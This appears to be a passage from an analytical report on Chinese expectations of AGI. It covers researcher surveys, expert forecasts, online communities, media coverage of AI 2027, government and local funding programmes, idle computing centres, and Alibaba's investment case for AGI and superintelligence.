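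In later rounds of the survey, the overall forecast moved earlier and the regional gap narrowed. The date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2061 in the first round and 2060 in both the 2019 round, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the 2022 round. It fell to 2047 in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In that survey, people educated in Asia expected human-level AI only 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap may have narrowed less than this suggests, because the 44-year gap in 2016 was with North Americans alone, whose forecasts were especially late. The newer figure also covers all of Asia, including India, Japan and South Korea.

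In 2023, the form of the question again affected the answers more than region did. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50 percent expected to wait 17 years, while the answers of those who gave the chance for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years.

Asian respondents gave a higher chance of an extremely good long-run outcome than North Americans did, with a median of 15 percent against 10. But they also gave a higher chance of AI causing human extinction, at 10 percent against 5.

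Researchers have underestimated how soon AI would gain at least one important ability. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems were doing so within about three. This is a reason to think the forecast of 2047 may be too late as well, though it doesn't show that researchers in any one region are better forecasters.

### Surveys inside China

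The most detailed Chinese survey is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). Zeng Yi researches brain-inspired AI, and Sun Kang works at a research center that Zeng founded. They collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, before most of the public had heard of AGI. Anyone could take part online, and the team spread the link through the messaging app WeChat. About 29 percent of participants were AI scholars or developers, and 63 people held honors from leading Chinese AI and computing organizations.

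Zeng and Sun defined AGI as AI that can do everything people can, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every respect. They used "strong AI" to cover both. More than three-quarters of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was possible. Among all participants, 77 percent thought people should develop it, and 68 percent thought it would pose a risk to human existence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64 percent, but only about 55 of them took part.

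Because the survey used one label for both human-level AI and superintelligence, the answers about whether to build strong AI are hard to interpret. A respondent who wanted human-level AI but not superintelligence had no way to say so. Zeng now treats the two very differently, and argues in *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026) for putting safety first.

Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI slightly later than foreign ones, which seems to contradict the 2017 international survey. They cite the 89 percent of participants who chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and compare this with 2109, the corresponding date for AI experts in a foreign survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. But Walsh asked experts when the chance of human-level AI would reach a given level, such as 90 percent. Zeng and Sun's 89 percent is the share of participants who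 chose any date, including early ones, and the rest presumably answered "never".

The most common answer in Zeng and Sun's survey was 2050, close to the 2044 implied by Chinese respondents' answers in the 2017 study, so the two surveys conflict less than Zeng and Sun thought. They also found that people in AI and the natural sciences were more likely to answer "never" than humanities scholars or people in other professions.

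The honored experts also chose the most advanced animal that autonomous AI could match before 2030. Autonomous AI here means AI that can adapt to challenges in its surroundings. About 27 percent said it would not exist by then, 21 percent chose a fruit fly, 16 percent a rat and only 5 percent a human. This scale fits the theories of scientists who want AI to learn through a body, but it is hard to place a language model on it, because a model that can prove theorems may still be worse than a fly at surviving.

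In 2020, CSET analysts polled two groups of Chinese researchers, general AI researchers and specialists in brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues report that 74 percent of those polled thought brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. The general AI researchers split evenly between expecting AGI in five to ten years and in more than ten, while the specialists leaned toward more than ten. Because "more than ten years" has no upper limit, little can be inferred from the poll about the specialists' timelines. Hannas and colleagues call the data "indeterminate", but still think it hard to deny that Chinese scientists imagine general AI arriving fairly early.

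*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, studied reactions to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In a 2024 poll of students at elite universities, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Those answers concern AI in general, and a student could give them without having thought about AGI.

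No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a large group of Chinese AI researchers when they expect AGI. The AAAI, a leading international association of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people with its 2025 report on the future of the field. But 53 percent were from North America, according to The Decoder, so the survey is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. The best figures on Chinese researchers' timelines therefore predate DeepSeek's breakthrough and AI's recent progress in mathematics.

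### Dated forecasts by Chinese experts

Without a recent survey, observers tend to rely on individual forecasts, which often predict different things. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. NBC Bay Area defined AGI as AI at least as smart as humans, and contrasted Li's view with Elon Musk's prediction of 2026.

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua gives dates more freely, but usually for robots and working life. In World Internet Conference (2026), Zhang hopes that in about ten years people will work only two days a week with no loss of pay. In Ge (2026), *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*, Zhang predicts that AI for robots and vehicles will have its breakthrough in about five years.

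| Expert | Date of forecast | Expected by | What the expert expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen, Pengcheng Laboratory | 2022 or earlier | 2030 | Chinese AI at the world's leading level |
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024 | After 2034 | AGI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans |
| Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua | Early 2025 | About 2095 | Models reliable enough to handle general language without supervision, if progress comes only from size |
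| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | Early 2026 | About 2035 | More robots than people |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | Early 2026 | About 2036 | A two-day working week |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | June 2026 | About 2031 | A ChatGPT-style breakthrough in physical AI |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | June 2026 | End of 2026 | A Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos |

Only Li's forecast is about AGI itself, and it gives a minimum wait rather than a date. Zhang's two-day week would require AI to take over a great deal of work, and some people would call AI that could do this AGI. ChatGPT was not AGI, and another breakthrough like it would not be either. Because the forecasts are about different things, their different timings may not reflect any disagreement.

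Some experts also define AGI in a way that makes a single arrival date less meaningful. On a panel that ChinaTalk translated, Zhang Hongjiang, the former chairman of BAAI, said that AGI "emphasizes generality or universality". Zhang was arguing that general models would displace specialized products, and pointed out that some companies go bankrupt whenever OpenAI adds a feature. If AGI means generality in this sense, it can arrive gradually as general models displace more companies' products.

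### The "Way to AGI" wiki

Hobbyists use "AGI" even more loosely. The "Way to AGI" wiki, which began in April 2023, is a huge collection of guides, links and events on a platform owned by ByteDance. When Qian examined it in September 2025, its front page had 4.5 million views. The community behind it claimed 8 million members, but the wiki had attracted only a little over 2 million unique visitors, so most members had apparently never used it.

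The editors recommend 129 foreign sources of information. Qian counts only three that focus on AGI: Goertzel, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Two others, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, come close to meeting that description. Most of the rest are investors, technology executives and researchers at well-known companies. Anthropic's Claude did the first sorting and Qian checked some of it, so the percentages for the larger groups are approximate. But even three times as many AGI sources would be a small part of the list.

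The list includes only foreign sources, so it can't show which Chinese writers the users read. Qian's other evidence partly fills that gap. Among hundreds of documents on the wiki, only two discuss AGI as a concept. Both are by the same author, and about three-quarters of one is about business trends. The wiki also ranks 26 AI leaders and quotes each one, but only two of the quotations mention AGI. The editors chose a remark about open-source software for DeepSeek's founder, who openly wants to build AGI.

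Most of the material teaches people to make money. Beginners learn to sign up for ChatGPT, build a simple chatbot without writing code, enter contests and sell what they make. Some contestants had been graphic designers or real estate agents, and Qian connects their interest to China's weak economy and AI's threat to such jobs. Other members sell them courses for up to 5,000 yuan. More scholarly projects, such as a database of research papers on agents, stopped within months.

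Qian's findings are compatible with CSET's count of papers because the two studies looked at different people and different material. CSET's team removed thousands of papers on routine applications to find research related to AGI, while Qian looked at everything on the wiki and found mostly routine applications. The wiki is good evidence that people use "AGI" as a fashionable label for AI in general, but it is little evidence of what researchers at DeepSeek or BIGAI believe.

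### Chinese coverage of AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and far surpasses people within about three years. A fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, falls behind an American one and steals its model. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity.

Researchers who searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, mostly for the first four days after the scenario's publication, found nine items about it. One was an article on two mainstream news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, which gave a timeline that included AGI in July 2027 and superhuman AI researchers by September but removed everything about China. A Chinese-subtitled video of an interview with two of the forecasters ended before the section on the race with China. Several bloggers also left out the rivalry. One blogger kept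 it, along with the stolen model and Taiwan, and presented the scenario as science fiction.

These omissions are better evidence of political caution than of beliefs about AGI. The writers told readers that AI might surpass people in two years, but most avoided describing a Chinese company as stealing or losing. Outsiders can't tell whether the writers, their editors or officials made the cuts.

A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu was franker and drew about 155,000 views. Some users called the scenario semi-science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, much as Zhu Songchun describes the race to general AI as an American story. Others objected to its portrayal of China. A few took it more seriously, one of them because its lead author had made accurate predictions in the past.

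Elsewhere, the two videos had only 105 and 844 views when the researchers checked, and one blog post had only 24. Several writers gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests they copied from each other. The nine items are therefore not independent reactions, and they can't show what the Chinese press as a whole thinks about AGI.

The researchers suggested watching censorship for signs of a change in official thinking. If Beijing came to see AGI as a national security issue, it might block foreign forecasts and impose a single message at home. In April 2025 people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though the site describes a coup against the Communist Party. This is consistent with the government not yet treating AGI as a security priority, but censors also tend to ignore material that few people read.

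## General AI as a case for public spending

Chinese governments have funded work under the heading of general AI since 2020. Budgets are a useful check on official language, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. Officials may have believed that AGI was coming, or they may have used a fashionable name for ordinary industrial policy. Scientists who wanted to build AGI may also have learned to describe their work in officials' terms.

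These explanations imply different patterns of spending. Officials who believed in AGI would concentrate money on a few ambitious projects and judge them by what the AI could do. Officials pursuing industrial policy would spend money on much the same things whatever the program was called. Scientists adapting to official language would continue the same research but describe it in the new terms.

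### Zhu Songchun's proposal and the founding of BIGAI

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星) is the Chinese name for the programs that gave the country nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. The country was poor, and the state succeeded by concentrating scientists and scarce materials on a few goals. Chinese speakers now use the phrase for that method as well as for the programs themselves.

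In March 2023 Zhu Songchun asked the state to give general AI the same status. Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature. As translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, Zhu compared the influence of AGI to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology and said the first country to achieve it would hold the "ace in the hole" in scientific competition.

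In the 2023 proposal, Zhu cited American spending as evidence of urgency. Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI and planned to add $10 billion, and the United States had spent over $2 billion on AGI research in university laboratories. Zhu wanted the Chinese state to plan its own clusters of technology, industry and investment funds. Less than two years later, Zhu complained that American companies used a story about AI to attract capital, although the proposal had used a similar story to ask for public money.

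The comparison with the bomb also has practical weaknesses. Scientists had no agreed test for general AI, whereas anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or a satellite had reached orbit. The state was the bomb's only customer, but companies were already paying to develop large models.

Other delegates made similar requests without using AGI to justify them. Liu Qingfeng, president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform and a national data platform for "cognitive intelligence large models". Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted to pair big technology companies with research institutes, on the model of Microsoft and OpenAI.

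The state did not launch the crash program Zhu wanted, but it had been funding his work on a smaller scale since 2020. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found that Xi had invoked "Two Bombs, One Satellite" in general terms but had not applied it to AGI. The South China Morning Post reported in 2020 that Peking University was working with the city of Beijing and the central government to set up a new institute, which became BIGAI. The Jamestown Foundation names the science and education ministries among BIGAI's backers.

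CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes premises for 1,000 staff and about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. It calls the institute (BIGAI) the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. According to BIGAI's brochure for the World Robot Conference, the institute and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI in 2023, and the education ministry supported a joint program to train students. Beijing's annual work report in 2024 mentioned Tong Tong, the institute's simulated child.

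BIGAI is the best evidence that some officials took AGI itself seriously. They backed it two years before ChatGPT, and Zhu recalled that many Chinese experts still considered AGI unreachable in 2022. The officials may also have wanted to bring Zhu, a famous scientist, back to China, and a research institute was the natural thing to offer him.

### Beijing's measures of May 2023

Beijing's city government issued its measures for general AI on May 23, 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). That was less than four weeks after the Politburo first promoted the term. In the official English text, the Beijing municipal government (2023) set out to promote the "innovation-based, rational, and sustainable growth" of the city's AGI sector. The 21 measures cover the following:

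| Subject | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3 | Two public computing centers; one platform to manage capacity from several clouds |
| Training data | 3 | Collections of Chinese text; a service for labeling data by crowdsourcing |
| Large-model research and tools | 4 | Training methods, evaluation, software for AI chips |
| New routes to general AI | 1 | Agents, embodied AI, brain-inspired AI |
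| Applications | 6 | Government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars, city management |
| Supervision | 4 | Security assessments, data protection, research ethics |

Ten of the 21 measures provide infrastructure for large models, and only one is about finding new routes to general AI. The city did not state a budget for any of them. Since computing centers cost far more than theoretical research, large-model infrastructure probably accounted for a larger share of the money than of the measures.

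The Jamestown Foundation calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. That description fits the title and the eleventh measure, but a city that wanted only a strong large-model industry would also have needed almost all the other measures.

Districts turned such aims into budget lines. Zhongguancun Science City, the technology zone in northwest Beijing, published draft measures in February 2025 with an annual limit for each kind of support:

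- **Research:** up to 300 million yuan a year for new large-model architectures, brain-inspired AI and other core technology, with at most 30 million for one project.
- **Computing:** up to 300 million yuan a year in subsidies. A company using Chinese-made computing could reclaim half its bill, up to 20 million yuan.
- **Data:** up to 50 million yuan a year in rewards for suppliers of good data sets.

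A model company that spent 40 million yuan on Chinese-made computing would get 20 million back, and 15 such companies would use up the whole annual subsidy, even if none of them were pursuing AGI. The research funding is the most likely source of money for scientists like Zhu and Zeng, but it also covers improvements to ordinary large models. These sums are maximums in a draft, so they don't show how much the zone paid out.

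Beijing soon stopped putting general AI in the titles of its main plans. In July 2024 it issued the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*. Wang Nan (2026) reports in the newspaper China City News that the city wrote this plan partly to carry out the general AI measures. The plan aimed for three to five advanced base models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful uses. A plan from January 2026 aims for a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan within two years. In July 2026 the city issued measures on AI agents.

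The kinds of support changed less than the names. In October 2025, draft measures for Beijing's sub-center, a new administrative district east of the city, offered companies vouchers for up to 30 percent of their computing costs and 10 percent of their data purchases, with AI+ as the stated purpose.

### Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai

Anhui, an inland province in eastern China, adopted the term "general AI" more firmly than Beijing did. The provincial government's *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023) ("Three-Year Action Plan for General AI") aims to "seize the commanding heights" of general AI. It calls computing the precondition, data the foundation and models the core. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) gives a target of 14,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) of computing power by 2025.

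The plan also promises to build on Anhui's early lead in "cognitive intelligence large models". Liu Qingfeng used this phrase at the national meetings that spring, and iFlytek is based in the provincial capital, Hefei. Supporting general AI in Anhui therefore also meant supporting an important local company.

Anhui is unusual in having disclosed its actual spending. The head of its science department said in December 2025 that the province had paid out 308 million yuan under two versions of its special policy (Science and Technology Daily, 2025). The second version, from August 2025, refunds 20 percent of the development cost of outstanding applications, up to 1 million yuan, according to Taibo's summary (2025). Scientific application centers can receive up to 10 million yuan (GMT8 Press, 2025). The policy, though named for general AI, thus includes many payments for putting existing AI to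 use.

The province's annual general AI competition has similar aims, and officials seem to use it mainly to recruit businesses. More than 1,300 teams have entered since it came to Anhui, over 80 percent of them from other provinces. The 2025 contest had special tracks for biomedicine, tourism, manufacturing and the metaverse. At the awards ceremony, local governments signed preliminary agreements to bring more than 30 projects to Anhui.

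Inner Mongolia held its own general AI competition in Ulanqab in December 2023, drawing more than 120 companies. The city has cheap electricity, is close to Beijing and was already attracting data centers. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) ("500 AI Computing Centers Nationwide") says that Ulanqab's data-center capacity had grown more than tenfold by mid-2026, from 1.2 to 12.5 gigawatts, but the later figure includes planned centers and the earlier one covers only those in operation. Ulanqab mostly supplies electricity and buildings, which data centers need for any kind of AI.

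In October 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and other city departments cited a general AI "innovation ecosystem" as one reason for their measures to support large models. The Politburo had used almost the same words that April. In April 2025, the commission used general AI as a category in a call for projects, with five priorities: embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence.

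The 2025 list reflects real ideas about what large language models lack, and it resembles the research agenda of Zhu and other critics. However, its scientific AI tasks include specialized models for particular fields of research. Its embodied AI tasks include robot hands, joints and batteries, so a company could win support under a general AI program by making a better battery.

### Wuhan's social simulator

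Wuhan has tried to apply Zhu's ideas to running the city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects that began separately. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. A computing center opened that month with 100 petaflops of capacity and had reached 400 by September 2024, when it reportedly served 300 companies.

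In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", in which software agents with their own values interact in a three-dimensional model of a city. Officials could use the simulator to test policies before adopting them. In March 2025 a BIGAI researcher described a virtual society of millions of people.

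According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers expect AI to learn from life in the city and develop into AGI. The researchers themselves expect Beijing to extend the system nationwide if it works. The evidence that the simulator exists is stronger than the evidence that it will lead to AGI. Its announced uses, such as monitoring crowd movements and warning early of social problems, would appeal to officials with no interest in AGI. Zhu also promised that it would improve "the modernization level of national governance", a standard official aim.

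The researchers cite a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulations with many agents but does not name Wuhan's project. The guide is stronger evidence that central research money was available for general AI as a scientific subject than that the state backed this simulator. It calls for work on "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks", which is much closer to Zhu's theory than anything in Anhui's application subsidies.

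### The industry ministry's call

MIIT, the industry ministry, often uses a method called 揭榜挂帅, in which the government posts a list of tasks and organizations volunteer to do them. MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业* (2023) ("On Organizing Future Industries in 2023") used this method in a call that listed general AI alongside the metaverse. The ministry would shortlist about five organizations for each task, give them up to two years, and name no more than three winners after outside testing. It asked the bodies nominating applicants to add money and other support, so local governments probably bore much of the cost.

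The 1,024 processors per cluster that ChinaTalk's Skeptic thought unambitious are a minimum in the call's task list. The list also asks for more than 500 petaflops per cluster and, under a separate task, for a Chinese training chip capable of at least 500 teraflops, or half a petaflop. At that speed, 1,024 chips would provide 512 petaflops, just above the cluster target. The ministry apparently wanted to prove that Chinese chips and software could work together at a useful scale, which is a sensible goal for a chip industry but would not by itself produce AGI.

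In 2025 the ministry dropped the heading "general AI" but kept its hardware goals. Its call for future industries that year covers quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen. AI got a separate call late in the year, titled "empowering new industrialization". The new task list again includes training chips and computing clusters, with targets for 2027, including chips that reach 90 percent of the performance of advanced foreign ones.

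The later call also shows how a ministry can draw in local money. Most provinces could nominate up to 50 projects. Six places that had offered supporting measures, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, could nominate 20 more.

### The largest announced sums

In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support for AI over five years. The chief executive of Zhipu and the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory helped chair the launch. Both organizations want to build general AI. The bank's chairman called large models a "strategic pillar" of national security.

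The bank said it would provide the trillion yuan through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so most of it is not government spending in the ordinary sense. Borrowers have to repay loans, and insurance pays out only when someone makes a claim. The program also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The chairman named computing centers in China's eight designated data-center hubs as a priority, so a good deal of the money may go to infrastructure that AGI developers could use. But banks prefer borrowers who can repay on schedule, and a profitable data center is more likely to do that than a laboratory working on a new theory of intelligence.

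State investment funds can take more risk. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has about $8.2 billion, or roughly 60 billion yuan, according to labindex's *BAAI*, an anonymous web page. The third round of the state semiconductor fund has $47 billion, and could support chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI. An earlier national "megaproject" for AI spent only about $300 million, which ChinaTalk says went to dozens of small research projects.

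Cities announce funds too. Hangzhou's draft AI plan (2025) set a target of more than 100 billion yuan for funds that invest in AI, but the published draft had asterisks in place of the targets for computing power and industry revenue.

| Program | Announced sum | Meaning of the sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun draft, 2025 | 650 million yuan a year | Combined ceiling for research, computing and data | Mostly large models |
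| Anhui, to December 2025 | 308 million yuan | Money paid out | General AI by title, including many applications |
| Hangzhou draft, 2025 | Over 100 billion yuan | Target size of investment funds | AI at large |
| Bank of China, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Loans, investment and other finance on offer | AI and related industries |
| National AI fund | About $8.2 billion | Reported size of the fund | AI industry |

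Only Anhui's figure is for money that someone has received. It is equal to about 0.03 percent of the Bank of China's program.

Figures published since the March 2026 Five-Year Plan cover AI as a whole. ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China plans to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030 and build clusters of 100,000 chips. Capacity reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June, up 177 percent in a year.

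Beijing's city government (2026) reported that the city's AI industry had raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year, over 30 percent of the national total. This figure measures fundraising by the industry, not spending by the city. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), a less reliable source, estimates that Chinese AI investment will double in 2026, while models bring in only $10.7 billion in revenue. None of these sources gives a separate amount for the plan's search for "paths" to general AI.

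### Idle computing centers

Public support has produced more computing capacity than customers use. By June 2026 China had over 500 AI computing centers in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu. CAICT, a government think tank, found that Chinese centers could supply about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent.

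Some reports give lower figures, partly because they measure something else. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put average use below 30 percent. In *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) ("Beware the Computing Bubble"), another article on Huxiu, Zhang explains that the chips run at about 60 percent of their rated speed and carry about 50 percent of a full load, which multiply to 30 percent.

The article concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing are wasted on idle machines, but by Zhang's numbers, only about half the capacity is idle. The rest of the loss comes from chips running below their rated speed, which happens to some extent in every cluster.

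A JPMorgan report gives an even higher estimate, that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centers may be idle. The news site Guancha (2026) objects that this figure mixes AI centers with ordinary data centers. It lists five measures of "utilization", on which the same center can score differently: whether racks contain machines, whether the machines are on, how heavily the chips are used, how much useful training they do, and whether anyone pays.

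The problem is real on any of these measures. One center in western China with about 1,000 chips had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30 percent of its installed capacity, yet it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Unused chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a center built early can be obsolete before customers arrive.

At the same time, good computing power is scarce. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes a Shanghai network executive who said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between suppliers and users. A developer that needs thousands of well-connected advanced chips cannot rent small groups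 of older ones in several provinces instead. In March 2023, before the main building boom, Kou Gang, a professor and adviser, told the national meetings that regional computing centers were isolated from each other and ran different systems.

Local incentives help explain why. Huxiu says governments judge AI computing centers by investment, number of racks and theoretical computing power, while companies look at card-hours, how full the racks are and the cost of running a model. In 2024 China had 458 tenders connected with these centers, and one county in Shandong planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties were still competing for data centers in July 2026, sometimes beating major cities. Subsidies also attracted investors who knew little about the business.

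Central officials have begun to push back. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has tightened controls on new large centers and wants inefficient ones to consolidate. Shi Ke, a member of the same advisory body as Zhu, warned in early 2026 that computing centers could become "digital unfinished buildings", an allusion to the abandoned apartment blocks of China's property crisis. An official Party publication warned in November against building data centers without enough demand, according to Radar Digital.

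Newer targets also put more weight on use. In its late-2025 task list, the ministry asks for clusters that keep 80 percent of their core computing resources busy. Beijing's digital economy plan for 2026–2030 includes a target to raise the number of tokens produced per kilowatt-hour of electricity from 5 million to 20 million. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.

### Belief in AGI, industrial policy and borrowed language

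Most public spending on AI follows the pattern of industrial policy. *China's Approach to AI* (2026), by Haiqing Yu, describes a state that supplies energy, computing, chips and trained people, then lets companies compete. Officials do the same for other industries. According to a count cited by Huxiu, 119 cities mention AI in their new five-year plans, which ranks it fourteenth, while 257 mention drones and other low-altitude or general aviation, and 217 mention advanced equipment. If city leaders generally expected AGI within a few years, they would probably give AI at least as much attention as drones.

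Governments have also spread computing across the country, which is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. A government racing to build AGI would put its best chips in a few places, as China once did with its nuclear scientists. The plan for clusters of 100,000 chips is a move toward concentration, which ChinaTalk had said could change its view. But the commercial case for bigger clusters has grown as well. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, so operators have reason to build large clusters just to serve existing customers.

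Scientists' use of official language explains a smaller part of the spending. In March 2024, a year after the atomic bomb comparison, Zhu told reporters that AGI was a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's new economic slogan, and CGTN (2024) put the claim in its headline. Premier Li Qiang promoted AI+ at the same annual meetings, as Nancy Yu recounts in *Two Sessions on AI*. Zhu had found a new reason for officials to support the same theory and institute, but he still made the older argument, calling AGI "a key battlefield in global technological competition" in remarks published by Ma, Cheng and colleagues in *What CPPCC members say* (2024).

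Officials also borrow from scientists. Hangzhou's draft calls general AI the "core engine" of new quality productive forces, combining the scientists' term with Xi's slogan. People can sign such a document without settling what general AI means. Cities can expect new companies and tax revenue from it, and scientists can expect laboratories.

Belief in AGI is most plausible as an explanation for research funding, such as the support for BIGAI and the science foundation's guide. The stated goals of these programs include abilities that existing AI lacked, and BIGAI's backers committed themselves before "AGI" was a fashionable term. But the officials who approve a grant may know only that respected scientists consider the subject important.

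## General AI as a case for company investment

Unlike a city, a company that wants to spend far more on AI than its AI products earn has to justify the spending to shareholders, who can sell their shares, and banks, which can refuse to lend. It does so by pointing to what future AI will earn, so forecasts of AI capability become arguments for investment. Alibaba has made this case in unusual detail since early 2025, and as a listed company it publishes accounts that show what it did next.

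### The argument from wages

In February 2025 a Citigroup analyst asked Alibaba's managers how much they planned to spend on AI and what it would do to profits. Wu Yongming, the chief executive, known in English as Eddie Wu, answered that the company's "first and foremost goal" was to pursue AGI. Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* ("Transcript of Alibaba's Q3 2025 Earnings Call") gives Wu's reasoning in the interpreter's English:

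1. AGI is AI that can replace or achieve 80 percent of human capabilities.
2. Wages, for mental and physical work together, make up about half of world output.
3. AGI could therefore influence or even replace half of world output.

Alibaba Cloud published a more cautious version of the conclusion, writing that if AGI is achieved, the AI industry will "very likely become the world's largest industry".

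The second step is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, of which $50 trillion goes to wages. If 80 percent of human capabilities meant 80 percent of paid work, AGI could do work that now earns $40 trillion. But employers would not pay that much, because they would switch to AI mainly to save money. If they paid a tenth of the current wages, the AI industry would take in $4 trillion, well below what the world spends on health care. Competition could push the price lower still. Wu said on the same call that the differences between companies' models were narrowing, which usually forces sellers to compete on price.

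Still, a 2 percent share of that $4 trillion would bring Alibaba $80 billion a year in revenue, compared with the roughly $52 billion it plans to invest over three years. The bigger weakness is that the argument includes no date for AGI's arrival. AI chips are useful for perhaps five years, so if AGI arrives in 15, the chips Alibaba buys now will be obsolete by then.

Wu's second argument does not depend on AGI. Another analyst pointed out that DeepSeek was giving its models away and asked where the money would come from. Wu said the clearest source was cloud computing, because every model, free or not, has to run on someone's machines. He reported that 60 to 70 percent of new demand was for inference, or running finished models for users.

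Alibaba planned to spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than it had in the previous ten, and soon put the figure at 380 billion yuan. It held 378.5 billion yuan in net cash at the end of 2024, enough to pay for almost all of this, so Wu was asking shareholders for patience rather than new money. They seemed willing to be patient. Fortune (2025) reported that the shares rose as much as 11 percent that day, though sales had also recovered from a long slump.

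### From AGI to superintelligence

In September 2025 Wu gave a speech to developers that ChinaTalk (2025) called the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. AGI was now only a step on the way. The full text, in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, sets out three stages:

| Stage | What AI does | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from people, converses and reasons | Human knowledge in digital form |
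| Autonomous action | Breaks down goals that people set, uses tools, writes software | Tool use and coding |
| Self-iteration | Surpasses people | Raw data from the physical world, and AI that improves its own training |

Wu placed the AI of 2025 in the second stage, so only the third is a forecast. To support it, he described a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. He said an AI with all the data from the vehicles themselves could design a far better car. That may be true of the engine or the brakes, but a car's sensors record how people use the car they own, which is only partial evidence of what they would buy next.

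Wu also said that AGI now appeared inevitable. He cited technical results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and global investment in AI, which he said had reached $400 billion in a year and would exceed $4 trillion over the next five. Heavy spending makes better models more likely, but it is a circular reason for Alibaba to spend, because the other companies are spending based on similar forecasts.

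Wu's speech gave a reason to invest early, which the wage argument lacked. He predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms might survive worldwide. If so, a company that waits for AGI before building data centers will be too late. The prediction was also a sales pitch, since the developers in the audience were Alibaba's customers and would want a platform that lasts.

Wu said that token use was doubling every two to three months, which means growing 16 to 64 times in a year. Yet he expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centers to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26 percent a year. These figures are hard to reconcile unless growth in token use slows sharply or each token takes far less energy. The second is possible for a while. If models kept shrinking as fast as the Densing Law describes, the energy needed per token would fall about twelvefold a year, nearly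 enough to offset 16-fold growth in token use.

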